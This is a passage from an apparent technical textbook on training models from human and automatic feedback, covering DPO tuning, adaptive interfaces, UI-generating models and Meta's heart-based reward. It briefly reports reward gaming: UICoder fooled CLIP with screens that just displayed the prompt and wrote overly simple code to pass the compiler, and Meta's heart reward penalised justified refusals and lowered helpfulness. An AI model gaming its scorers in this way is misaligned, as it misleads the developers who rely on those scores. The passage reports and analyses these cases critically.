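The remaining budget should go to tuning. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen models of five sizes with many combinations of β and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they estimated that the best combination would beat the SFT model 73% of the time, while the worst combinations left the model worse than before DPO. For the two largest models, the settings that worked best on one preference data set were the worst of the nine tested on another.

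Picking the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs worked poorly and in one case selected the worst settings for chat. That loss measures how well the model ranks replies it is given, which can improve while the replies it writes get worse. Short trial runs were more useful because the ranking of settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination only once and used AI judges for chat quality, so a team would still need people to compare replies from the last few candidate models.

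The best settings also depend on the goal. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the learning rate that gave the best results on knowledge and reasoning tests was five times the one that gave the best chat replies.

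## Interfaces that adapt their layout or learn to read their user's input

An adaptive interface changes its layout, content or interpretation of input to suit the user. Choosing a layout is a much smaller problem than writing a reply, because a designer can list every option in advance. Working out how well each layout serves a particular person, and how much moving a familiar button inconveniences them, is harder.

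### Layout adaptation as a decision process

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for the Intelligent Adaptation of User Interfaces* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues, 2024) describes a small prototype from the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain. Its interface has four settings.

| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Layout | List, or a grid with two, three, four or five columns |
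| Theme | Light or dark |
| Font size | Small, default or big |
| Information shown | All, some or none of the optional details |

These settings allow 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 90 designs. The state combines the current design with the design the user would like, which makes 90² = 8,100 states. Thirteen actions each set one of the values in the table, and a fourteenth leaves the interface unchanged. A fuller state would also include the device and the surroundings, so the interface could respond when someone moves from a desktop computer to a phone, or from a quiet office to a noisy café.

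The system can reach any of the 90 designs in four actions or fewer. If the reward depended only on the final design, a program could score all 90 and pick the best without reinforcement learning. Planning becomes useful when an early layout change can make a later one harder for the user to cope with.

A discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γᵗ. Suppose a new layout lowers the reward by 1 point now, then raises it by 0.2 points at every later step. The later gains are worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points if γ = 0.9, so the change is worth making, but only 0.2 points if γ = 0.5, so it isn't.

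### Rewards from models of the user

The reward can come from a formula that predicts how well people will use a design. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Todi, Leiva and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to menus of up to 20 items. The system can move or swap items or whole groups, add or remove a dividing line, or leave the menu unchanged. The reward is the predicted reduction in the time it takes to select an item, with more weight on items the user selects often.

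The prediction covers three ways of searching a menu. In serial search, people read from the top until they find the item. In foraging search, they check the first item of each group and read only the groups that look relevant. In recall search, they look straight at the place where they remember the item. The program estimates how well someone remembers an item's position from their past selections:

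activation = sum of 1/√(time since each selection)

Two selections, 4 and 25 units of time ago, give an activation of 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.7. The program assumes people try to recall a position when its activation is at least 0.5, so here it would predict that they look directly at it. If the item has moved, the formula adds a penalty for surprise and then a slower search.

A menu change can speed up one kind of search and slow down another. Suppose that moving "Export" to the top would save 0.4 seconds in serial search and 0.2 in foraging, but add 0.3 in recall. The average is a saving of 0.1 seconds, so a system that used the average would move the item. Todi and colleagues also describe a conservative rule that uses the worst of the three results, which would leave "Export" where it is.

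A menu with 15 items and up to eight dividing lines has more than 500 possible changes, so there are more than 60 billion sequences of four changes. The program samples these sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the ones that look best so far. It can also plan several changes and show the user only the final menu. Planning ten changes ahead took 39 seconds with full simulation and about 8 seconds with a neural network that estimated the results.

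In tests on simulated users, the system found an improvement 92.7% of the time with full simulation and 89.6% with the network. These tests can't show that the menus got better for people, because they scored the changes with the same formulas the system used to choose them. Todi and colleagues therefore had 18 people make 6,480 selections from 15-item menus.

| Menu | Average selection time | Average below the top three items |
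|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | 2,162 ms | 2,454 ms |
| Fixed | 2,283 ms | |
| Reordered by how often the user clicked each item | 2,298 ms | 2,799 ms |

The planned menus were about 5% faster than the fixed ones, which would save 12 seconds over 100 selections. The menus started in random order, which left more room for improvement than a menu that a designer had already grouped sensibly. Each person also made only 60 selections from each menu, in a single sitting, which is much less practice than people get with software they use every day.

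Someone has to write formulas like these for each kind of interface. *MARLUI* (Langerak, Christen and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with a second learning system. A simulated user learns to complete tasks by pointing and clicking, while an interface agent observes and learns which changes help the simulated user finish. Training needs no data from real people. In a test with 12 people, the interface agent did about as well as systems trained on real user data.

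A reward based on speed doesn't measure whether people like the result. Someone may prefer a dark theme or larger text even if the change saves no time, and a general formula for menu search can't predict that preference.

### Adding what the user prefers

The 2024 Valencia prototype combines a general reward with a personal one:

reward = (1 − σ) × G + σ × I

G is how well a design tends to work for people in general. I is how closely it matches the individual's preferences, measured here as the share of the four settings that match what the user wants. σ, which is between 0 and 1 and is not the logistic function, sets the balance between G and I.

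Suppose a user wants a list, and the other three settings already match. The values of G are invented.

| Design | G | I | Reward, σ = 0.25 | Reward, σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| List | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The system would choose the grid at σ = 0.25 and the list at σ = 0.75. The choice switches at about σ = 0.55.

Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues trained the prototype on simulated users with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the future reward of every action in every state. After 60,000 practice runs, it usually adapted an interface in three or four steps, with an extra step at σ = 0.5 and 0.75. The designs matched the simulated users' preferences best when σ was 0.75 or 1. Total reward was highest when σ was 0 or 0.25, but that comparison is not very informative because changing σ also changes what the reward measures.

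G came from a model that predicts engagement, so the system had no direct measure of how easy the interface was to use. The team recorded the clicks and scrolls of 25 students shopping in an online catalogue, then used a program to generate similar examples, bringing the total to 310 without adding new people. The students saw only lists and grids in light and dark themes, so their behaviour provided no evidence on font size or the amount of information shown. The model's mean squared error was 0.055. If engagement ran from 0 to 1, a typical error would be about 0.23, large enough to reverse many comparisons between designs.

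Human feedback could correct some of these errors, but whether it would help was an open question. Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2023) registered their plan, *A Comparative Study on Reward Models for UI Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, before collecting data. In it, they point out that the best change to an interface isn't obvious to people either, and they chose not to predict that feedback would improve the results.

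### The Valencia trial

The most direct test of using human feedback to adapt a whole interface is the later trial in which Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues gave each user a personal preference model. They recruited 33 master's students in computer science, 15 of whom worked as software developers.

In the first stage, the students compared pairs of video clips on how usable and attractive the interfaces looked. Each clip lasted about four seconds and showed an interface going through several changes to its layout, font size, amount of information, theme, and menu style (list or dropdown). Half of the 64 clips showed a site for online courses and half a trip planner.

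The software used the students' answers to place each new clip in a sorted list. It compared the clip with one near the middle of the list, then with one near the middle of the half where it belonged, and so on until it found the clip's place. The students gave 8,356 answers, or about 253 each.

That is close to the minimum. There are 32! ways to order 32 clips, and each answer can at best rule out half of the orders that remain, so sorting one set takes at least log₂(32!) ≈ 118 comparisons on average, and sorting two takes at least 235. Comparing every pair within each set would take 2 × (32 × 31)/2 = 992 comparisons per student. Sorting all 64 clips into one list would take at least 296, more than the students' average, so the software must have kept a separate list for each site.

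Sorting saves work by inferring some preferences from others. If a student prefers A to B and B to C, the software assumes they prefer A to C. It asked about roughly a quarter of the pairs and inferred the rest. These inferences fail when a student's preferences are circular.

It also leaves little room for mistakes. Placing a clip took about four comparisons on average. If students answered correctly 84% of the time, the rate calculated earlier for annotators when each pair had one correct answer, they would place only 0.84⁴ ≈ 50% of the clips without an error. Errors between two nearly equal clips do little harm, but an error in the first comparison can put a clip in the wrong half of the list. Repeating a few comparisons would have shown how consistent each student was. There was time for this, since watching the 253 pairs each student compared takes about 34 minutes if the clips play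 one after the other.

In the second stage, the team trained a separate agent for each student. The engagement model based on 25 people's shopping behaviour provided the initial reward, which a small neural network trained on the student's own answers adjusted. Each agent trained for one million steps in a simulation using GA3C, an algorithm that, like PPO, learns both a policy and an estimate of the expected reward. One computer trained all 33 agents in three days, or about two hours per student.

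In the third stage, every student used one of the two sites with their own agent and the other site with a fixed interface. They planned a five-day trip on a limited budget or picked online courses to improve their skills, then filled in two questionnaires. The four groups of students differed in which site had the adaptive interface and which interface they used first.

| Measure | Adaptive | Fixed | Difference (95% interval) |
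|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.90 | 5.93 | 0.97 (0.74 to 1.20) |
| Engagement, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.18 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.41) |

The gain in satisfaction is about one standard deviation of the students' scores, which is a big effect for a change of layout. The gain in engagement is about 0.4 standard deviations. The engagement score comes from answers to 31 questions on topics such as attention, novelty, ease of use and appearance. It doesn't measure how long the students would have kept using the site or whether they would have come back.

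Using one interface first could also have affected how students rated the other. Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that it hadn't, because the four groups' scores didn't differ significantly. But each group had only about eight students, and one group's satisfaction was 0.88 points above another's, with an interval from −0.04 to 1.79. An effect as large as the main result is therefore still possible.

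### What produced the gain

Since the control was a fixed interface, the trial can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of adaptation in general. The students could also see which interface was adapting, and they had spent time teaching it, which may have made them more generous. Adding other versions of the interface could test these explanations.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
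|---|---|
| Student's own agent against a fixed interface (the Valencia trial) | The combined effect of adaptation, feedback and expectations |
| Student's own agent against one trained only on the general reward | The effect of adding personal feedback |
| Student's own agent against another student's | Whether the feedback has to come from the same person |
| Student's own agent against a fixed copy of a design the student ranked highly | Whether the interface has to keep adapting |

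The third comparison would take little extra work because the agents already exist. Students wouldn't know whose agent they had. If personal feedback accounted for half of the gain in satisfaction, a trial of the same size and precision would easily detect it. Detecting half of the gain in engagement would be much harder and would take roughly 170 people.

The 2023 plan included a comparison of adaptive interfaces with and without feedback. Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2025) carried it out in *A comparative study on reward models for user interface adaptation* and found no significant gain from a single model shared by all users. The team credits the better result to the personal models, though the study may not establish that personal feedback works and shared feedback doesn't.

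But the team didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and differences in the participants, tasks or training could also explain the results. Even without those differences, finding a significant effect in one study but not the other doesn't show that the effects differ. Suppose the shared model had raised satisfaction by 0.5 points, give or take 0.6, which is not significant. That gain would be 0.47 points smaller than the personal model's, give or take 0.64, and this difference wouldn't be significant either.

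The students were also unusually comfortable with software, and each used the adaptive interface for one short task in a laboratory. The reward model came from an online shop, while the test used courses and trips. This difference makes the positive result somewhat more impressive, but it also suggests that the personal feedback or adaptation itself may have mattered more than the engagement predictions.

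Most of the follow-up work so far comes from the same researchers. The team has published its materials and code, but no independent group appears to have repeated the trial. Gaspar-Figueiredo, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *User experience with adaptive user interfaces*, compare how people perform with adaptive interfaces and which ones they prefer. They note that earlier evaluations relied mainly on standard usability measures and much less on neurological ones. The lead researcher's Researchr profile, *Daniel Gaspar Figueiredo*, also lists a 2026 paper on keeping people involved while an interface adapts. In the Valencia trial, all the feedback came before the students used the adaptive interface, so the agents couldn't learn from how the students reacted to it.

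### Decoders that learn from corrections

Some adaptive interfaces keep the same layout and learn to interpret the user's input. For example, people who can't use a keyboard can type by looking at words on a screen while a decoder predicts the word from a webcam image of their eyes. An ordinary decoder stops learning after it has been trained on a fixed set of examples, so it can keep making the same mistake.

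*X2T* (Jensen Gao, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues, 2021) uses backspaces to keep improving a decoder that turns a user's input into words. If the user deletes a word right after the decoder types it, the word was probably wrong, so the user doesn't have to rate the output separately. X2T trains a model to predict this feedback from the user's input and the typed word, then uses the predictions to adjust an existing decoder.

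In a simple version of the adjustment, the program multiplies the existing decoder's probability for each word by the predicted chance that the user will keep that word. It then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The numbers below are invented.

| Word | Existing decoder | Predicted chance that the user keeps it | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
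| train | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| rain | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| plain | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The decoder would now type "rain" instead of "train". This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the existing decoder as the reference model, β = 1, and the logarithm of the predicted chance as the reward. The existing decoder matters most at the start because it keeps the interface usable while the feedback model has too few corrections to predict well.

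In a study of 12 people who typed by gaze, X2T improved on the decoder it started from. Other tests used handwriting samples from 60 people and a brain implant in one participant.

A backspace is easier to interpret than a click on a menu, but it is still an imperfect signal. People delete correct words when they change their minds, and they leave wrong words in place when the meaning is clear or correcting them is tiring. If 30 of every 100 words are wrong and the user deletes 24 of them, the decoder learns from the other six as though they were correct. People who find typing hardest may well correct the least, so the decoder could get its least accurate feedback from the users who need it most.

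### When the user is learning too

In the X2T study, users adapted to the decoder as it adapted to them, for example by producing input that was easier for it to read. This is called co-adaptation, and it makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. If accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, the decoder may have improved, or the user may have learned to look at words more deliberately. Retesting the same user on the original decoder for a few minutes would help separate the two. If accuracy is still 80%, most of the improvement came from the user.

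*First Contact* (2022), by Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, goes further and uses no corrections. Its premise is that people's commands are less noisy when an interface feels intuitive. The reward is the mutual information between the user's commands and what happens on the screen, a measure of how well one predicts the other. A cursor that reliably moves left after one gesture and right after another gets a high reward, while one that moves at random gets almost none. This lets an interface start from a random reading of the input and improve as someone tries to use it. However, the reward doesn't measure whether the user achieved their goal, so a consistent but awkward control scheme could also score well.

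Co-adaptation can go wrong if the user and the decoder both change quickly. For example, if the decoder reads a user's gaze too far to the right, the user may learn to look slightly left of a word. When the decoder then corrects its error, the user's new habit causes mistakes. Updating the decoder less often, or only between sessions, gives people time to adjust.

The same problem explains why moving layouts disorient people. In Todi and colleagues' experiment, participants found menus reordered by frequency confusing and couldn't remember where items were. One described skipping the top of the menu and then having to go back to it. Fifteen of the 18 participants noticed that these menus were changing, but only two worked out how. With the planned menus, participants noticed that related items had moved into groups, which helped them search.

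In their 2023 plan, Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues list the main risks of adaptation. The system can misidentify what the user needs, interrupt what they are doing, change unexpectedly, or change without explanation. Predicting the user's tastes more accurately addresses only the first risk.

Suppose a new menu saves 0.12 seconds per selection once the user has learned it, but the first five selections each take two seconds longer. The user then needs about 83 selections to make up the lost ten seconds. Someone who uses the menu ten times a week would need about eight weeks, and if the menu changed every month, they would never recover the lost time.

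Short clips are a poor way to measure how much a layout change disrupts users' habits. A student who watches a four-second video of a grid turning into a list has no habits in that interface, so their feedback shows whether they like the look of the list, not how annoyed they would be if a layout they knew changed. A team could collect some of its feedback from people who have used one layout for a week, then subtract from the reward a penalty for each item that moves. This would work like a KL penalty, with the layout the user already knows as the reference model.

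Users also need a way to judge whether an adaptation worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid much more attention to how systems learn from feedback than to how people can tell whether their feedback improved the system. The study uses a library of policies trained in advance, which approximates personal training without the computation that would require. For layouts, such a library would also make it easy to show users the old and new versions side by side, and to restore the old one if they prefer it.

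## Models that generate interfaces

A language model can write a new interface instead of choosing from a fixed set of layouts. It writes the code from a description such as "a page for browsing holiday photos, with a button that switches between a list and a grid". A browser or phone simulator renders the code, and a judge scores the screenshot or tries out the working page. Programs can reliably check some qualities of the result, but others depend on taste.

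| Question | Judge | What the judge can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code compile and load? | Compiler or browser | Everything about the design |
| Does the screenshot match the description? | Vision-language model | Small faults, and anything off the first screen |
| Does the list/grid button work? | AI agent that clicks it | Whether a person would notice the button |
| Does the page look good? | Designers or users | Faults that a quick look doesn't reveal |

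### Filtering the model's own code

Wu, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *UICoder*, trained a model to write interfaces in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building apps, without any human feedback. They started with StarChat-Beta, an open model with 15 billion parameters that had seen almost no SwiftUI code. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model wrote 100,000 to 200,000 programs from descriptions of app screens, which took about a week.
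2. A compiler removed the programs that didn't compile.
3. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, compared each screenshot with its description, and the team kept the highest-scoring programs.
4. A clustering program grouped screens that looked alike and kept one from each group. The team then fine-tuned the model on what remained.

Only 0.4% of the first programs passed the filters. After four rounds, 79% of the programs for 200 new descriptions compiled, up from 3%.

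The model could exploit both automatic scoring methods. CLIP sometimes gave a high score to a screen that just displayed the text of the prompt, so the team also compared each screen with a screenshot of a real app. The compiler scored simple and complex programs the same if they compiled, which encouraged the model to avoid errors by writing very simple screens. The trained model still produced overflowing text, poor contrast and controls that some people couldn't use.

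Six members of the research team also made about 3,000 comparisons between models. The ratings imply that UICoder would beat StarChat-Beta 87% of the time, but a program that didn't compile lost automatically. UICoder's programs compiled 79% of the time and StarChat-Beta's 3%, which would produce almost exactly that figure even if the raters had no preference between working screens. GPT-3.5's programs compiled 88% of the time, which alone would give it about 55% of the wins against UICoder. The ratings imply 67%, so the raters probably preferred its designs too.

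The compilation rate fell to 75% after a further round using DPO. The team had ranked broken programs by their share of error-free lines, but a program with one error in 100 lines still doesn't run.

### Learning to score a screenshot

CLIP could identify a login page from a screenshot but was poor at assessing whether the page was well designed. In *UIClip*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) adapted it to assess design quality. They needed millions of examples, so they used a script to damage copies of nearly 300,000 web pages. The script applied up to three kinds of damage at a time, such as swapping the colours, adding random spacing or making the text almost the same colour as its background. This produced 2.3 million examples without human ratings, on the assumption that the original page was usually better than the damaged copy.

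UIClip scores each screenshot by how well it matches the description with the words "well-designed" added. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of screenshots, with this score as the reward. When one page in a pair was damaged, UIClip picked the other 87.1% of the time, but its overall accuracy of 75.1% implies that it was right on only about 63% of the pairs that designers had ranked. Adding designers' rankings to the training data changed the number of correct choices by about five out of 402 test pairs, which could easily be chance.

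A scorer like this can pick the best of several generated pages or serve as the reward in training. But it evaluates only one state of the interface, and its score doesn't show where a fault is.

### Rankings, comments, sketches and revisions

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, tested whether designers could teach a model more by doing what they normally do at work. They recruited 21 designers at Apple, with between 2 and more than 30 years of experience. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four kinds of feedback:

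- **Ranking:** choosing the better of two screens.
- **Commenting:** writing a list of criticisms of one screen.
- **Sketching:** drawing boxes or points on a screen and attaching a short comment to each.
- **Revising:** fixing the screen in design software.

The screens came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. For each description, the designers saw only screens that ranked in the top 8 of 32 by UIClip score, so they didn't waste time on obviously bad ones.

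The team turned the designers' feedback into preference pairs. When a screen was revised, the revision became the chosen item and the original the rejected one. For comments and sketches, Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote the page to follow the designer's advice, and the new version became the chosen item. The team then trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, starting from UIClip. Each reward model scored about 400,000 new pages. The team then used ORPO, a method related to DPO, to train the generator to prefer the highest-scoring page for each description to a random one.

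| Feedback | Items collected | Time per item | Researchers' agreement with the designers | Result for the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | Very low | No improvement |
| Commenting | 152 | 87 seconds | Below 63.6% | No improvement |
| Sketching | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% | Highest rating |
| Revising | 64 | 207 seconds | 76.1% | Slightly lower rating than sketching |

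Training on designers' sketches or revisions improved the original model, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Rankings didn't help, even though they produced almost six times as many pairs as sketches. Designers spent the same time on each kind of feedback, so these results suggest that sketching and revising are better uses of their time than ranking.

The agreement figures are harder to compare. A revision pair shows a screen before and after a professional tried to fix it, while a ranking pair shows two different designs that may be equally good. Revision pairs should therefore be easier to judge, even if people's tastes differ just as much. The comment and sketch pairs also depend on how well Qwen2.5-Coder followed the advice. "Make this text larger", attached to a box, is easier to carry out than "the screen has poor information hierarchy", which was more typical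 of the written comments.

In a second test, the reward model trained on just 181 sketches improved all three generators. The best one, based on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, beat GPT-5, a proprietary model that is probably far larger. The test covered only the first screen of each page, and all three generators came from the Qwen family. Six members of the research team judged the screens. They didn't know which model had made which screen, but they may have shared ideas about design that ordinary users don't. The first test had only 405 comparisons among six models, so it could have missed modest differences.

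### One reward for design

The 12 designers who ranked screens for UIClip all started by judging the same ten pairs. Their agreement was 0.37 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. With two equally popular options, two designers would pick the same screen about 68% of the time, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Apple's researchers agreed with designers' rankings less often, perhaps because filtering out the bad screens had left closer choices.

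A single reward is better suited to judging faults than personal preferences. UIClip's rankings matched designers' on 67.7% of pairs of AI-generated screens, many of which had visible faults, but on only 57.9% of pairs from real apps. Most designers would reject unreadable text, but iPhone and Android users may prefer different menus.

Revisions avoid some of this conflict. Suppose the total on a checkout page is hard to find. One designer highlights it in colour and another moves it away from the other text. They might disagree about which fix is better, but both would probably prefer either one to the original page. A reward model can learn that both fixes are improvements without ranking them against each other.

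To model the remaining differences, researchers need to know who made each choice. *DesignPref* (2025) records individual designers' preferences between mobile screens made by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) uses such choices to predict what a new user will like. For each new pair of screens, its model finds visually similar pairs that people have already judged and weights those judgments to suit the user. It then ranks several generated interfaces for that user. In a test with 12 new users, people preferred the results to every alternative, including interfaces generated from their own descriptions of what they liked. This fits the idea that people recognise a good design more easily than they describe one, although the sample was small.

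### Agents that use the page

A screenshot can't show whether a list/grid button works, so the agent in *FronTalk* (2026) can click, type, scroll, hover or upload a file. It receives a screenshot with every interactive element numbered, along with a text list of those elements, and can compare an element before and after an action to detect subtle changes.

*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this kind of test into a reward. An agent opens the generated page, chooses a series of actions, scores what happens after each one, and combines the results into a score for the page. The browser's clock stops while the agent decides, so a slow agent doesn't miss an animation or lose a game, but it could also approve a game that is too fast for people. The test ends when the agent decides to stop or runs out of allowed actions,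 so a broken button may not lower the score if the agent never reaches it.

*Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface* (2025) aims to generate websites where AI agents can complete as many tasks as possible. Large, plainly labelled buttons could help both agents and people, but an agent that reads a list of page elements might do just as well on a page that people find ugly or tiring.

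Such judges are easier to check when measurements are kept separate from opinions. *RefCraft* (2026), a test of pages built from a visual reference, measures each page at several widths, down to 390 pixels, about the width of a phone. A separate vision-language model rates the page's appearance, but it must first record what the page should show, what it does show and how the two differ.

Clear criteria also help people agree. *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tests how well AI models judge web pages, breaks each request into a tree of specific requirements. Human judges who used these trees agreed 89.7% of the time, compared with 68% for the designers. But they were mostly judging whether a page did what the request asked, so the higher agreement doesn't mean they shared the same taste.

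### Public voting arenas

In a voting arena, a user types a request, two anonymous models each build a page, and the user votes for the better one. LMArena's *WebDev Arena* opened in December 2024 and ranks models from these votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. Its voters can use the pages and judge them against their own requests, which designers comparing screenshots can't do.

However, a vote doesn't show which qualities the user was judging. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that a model can do well through anything that helps it make an appealing application that works as intended. A beautiful page with a broken button might lose to a plain page that works, and a reward model trained on that vote could wrongly learn to prefer plain pages. About 26% of votes were ties, many because both pages were bad.

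The requests are also an unusual sample. According to LMArena, website design made up only 15.3% of them, while games made up 12.1% and copies of existing sites 11.6%. When the operator, now called Arena, removed duplicates, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, though the rankings barely changed. Simon Willison pointed out in his weblog post *WebDev Arena* that the site specifically tested models' use of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three web technologies.

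Even a clear lead on a leaderboard barely predicts which model one person will prefer. On 9 January, the top two models on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) were 30 points apart. On the usual scale for such ratings, the leader would win about 54% of votes between them.

### Twenty designers for a week

If 20 designers each gave feedback for four hours a day over five days, they would spend 24,000 minutes in total. At the speeds in Apple's study, they could produce about 115,000 rankings, 19,700 sketches or 7,000 revisions in that time, though they would probably slow down over the week.

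A rough calculation can account for wrong labels. If each label is right with probability p, n labels are worth about n(2p − 1)² perfect ones. If two equally accurate people agree with probability a, (2p − 1)² equals 2a − 1. The sketches would then be worth 19,700 × 0.272 ≈ 5,400 perfect labels, and the revisions 7,000 × 0.522 ≈ 3,600. Rankings are so quick to make that they would be worth as much as the sketches if people agreed on just 52.3% of them. But the calculation assumes that every pair has a correct answer and is equally useful for training, and neither is likely to be true.

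The team should therefore measure agreement before committing the whole week:

| Time | Task for each designer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, first hour | Rank the same 200 pairs as everyone else | Measure agreement on this model's screens |
| Rest of Monday to Wednesday | Sketch on screens from many kinds of page | Provide most of the training data, about 10,800 items |
| Thursday | Revise the screens with the worst faults | Show designs the model wouldn't produce, about 1,400 items |
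| Friday | Repeat 40 of Monday's pairs, then use and compare pages from the old and new models | Measure consistency and test the result |

The first version of the new model can train on Thursday using the sketches. If each comparison on Friday takes about three minutes, there is time for roughly 1,500, which is enough to measure a win rate to within about 3 percentage points if the votes are independent.

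If Monday's agreement is well above 52%, the team could move a day from sketching to ranking and compare the resulting reward models. Written comments are the easiest to leave out, since they took longer than sketches and didn't improve Apple's generator. If designers repeat their own choices much more often than they agree with each other, the team should use the shared reward for faults and fit a separate one for each designer's style.

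## Learning from the users of a live product

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model that suggests code in Cursor, a programming editor, handles 400 million requests a day. At that rate, it handles about 115,000 requests every 25 seconds. Twenty designers could rank about that many pairs of screens in a week. The company can see whether the programmer accepted each suggestion the editor showed.

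A user signal is anything people do in a product that its developers treat as feedback, such as putting a heart on a message, complaining, or coming back the next day. Users react to answers to their own questions, but they aren't trying to grade those answers. They follow no grading instructions, don't react to most replies, and when they do react, it is partly out of mood and habit.

### Choosing a signal

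In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how Meta turned users' heart reactions into a reward for training its Meta AI assistant. They recommend choosing a signal that is common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Few signals meet all three conditions, and each can mislead in a different way.

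| Signal | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | The user liked the reply | People also give them for praise and goodbyes |
| Thumbs-down | Something went wrong | The reply may have been a justified refusal |
| Another message within ten minutes | The conversation is worth continuing | The first answer may have left something out |
| Accepted code suggestion | It matched what the programmer wanted | Short, obvious suggestions are easy to accept |
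| Edit that stays in the code | It was good enough to keep | Perhaps nobody has looked at it since |
| Complaint in the next message | The reply failed, and often why | Many dissatisfied users just leave |
| Return a week later | The product is useful, or a habit | Much besides the replies affects it |

To check whether reactions were linked to satisfaction, Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. Their regression controlled for other first-day activity, such as the number of prompts. A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving). The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

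This is weaker support for hearts than it looks. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages get one, so if the ratio means the share of messages with a heart, a 10-point increase is 100 times the average. Increasing hearts by 28%, the largest gain Meta achieved, adds 0.028 points. By the same relationship, that would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. This estimate also assumes that hearts cause people to stay, but enthusiastic users may be more likely both to give hearts and to stay.

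### Turning hearts into a reward model

A random sample of a million messages would contain about 1,000 hearts, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none.

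They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these examples to predict the probability of a heart, and named it P[Love]. The loss is −ln p for a reply with a heart and −ln(1 − p) for one without. Because hearts are so much more common in the training set than in real use, the raw scores are far too high as probabilities. The correction works on odds:

true odds = raw odds × (0.001/0.999) / (0.1/0.9) ≈ raw odds / 111

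A raw score of 0.5 means odds of 1, so the true odds are 1/111 and the true probability is about 0.9%. A raw score of 0.1 corresponds to a true probability of 0.1%, the average for all messages, and a raw score of 0.9 corresponds to about 7.5%. The correction assumes that the sampling was otherwise random and that the model fits its training data well. It never changes which of two replies scores higher, so a system that only picks the best of several replies doesn't need it.

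A bigger problem is that a missing heart doesn't mean dislike. Nearly all the replies that users appreciated are labeled 0, along with the bad ones. Users can also put a heart on the wrong reply. Someone who says thank you for good advice may put the heart on "You're welcome!" instead of the advice.

The data contain no pairs either, since each user saw one reply. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's older preference pairs, kept one reply from each and labelled it good or bad. A classifier trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. However, an annotator had compared every one of those replies with another, whereas most replies in a live product get no reaction.

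On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85. This means that, given a random reply with a heart and a random reply without one, the model scores the first higher 85% of the time. The two replies come from different conversations, so much of that figure could come from the model recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts.

A second test avoids this problem by keeping the prompts fixed. The team scored ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with the changes in hearts measured in A/B tests. The correlation was a strong 0.95, and even with only ten versions, the 95% interval was about 0.80 to 0.99. But none of those versions was trained directly on hearts, and a score can become a worse predictor once a model is trained to raise it. In two later versions that were trained directly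 on hearts, the average raw score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

P[Love] also tended to give justified refusals low scores and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Filtering the training data for safety barely reduced this bias against refusals, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to offset it.

### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Han and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. For each prompt, they generated four replies with the model and trained it on the one with the highest reward, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Three reward models covered helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three resulting models, each of which answered at least a million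 prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
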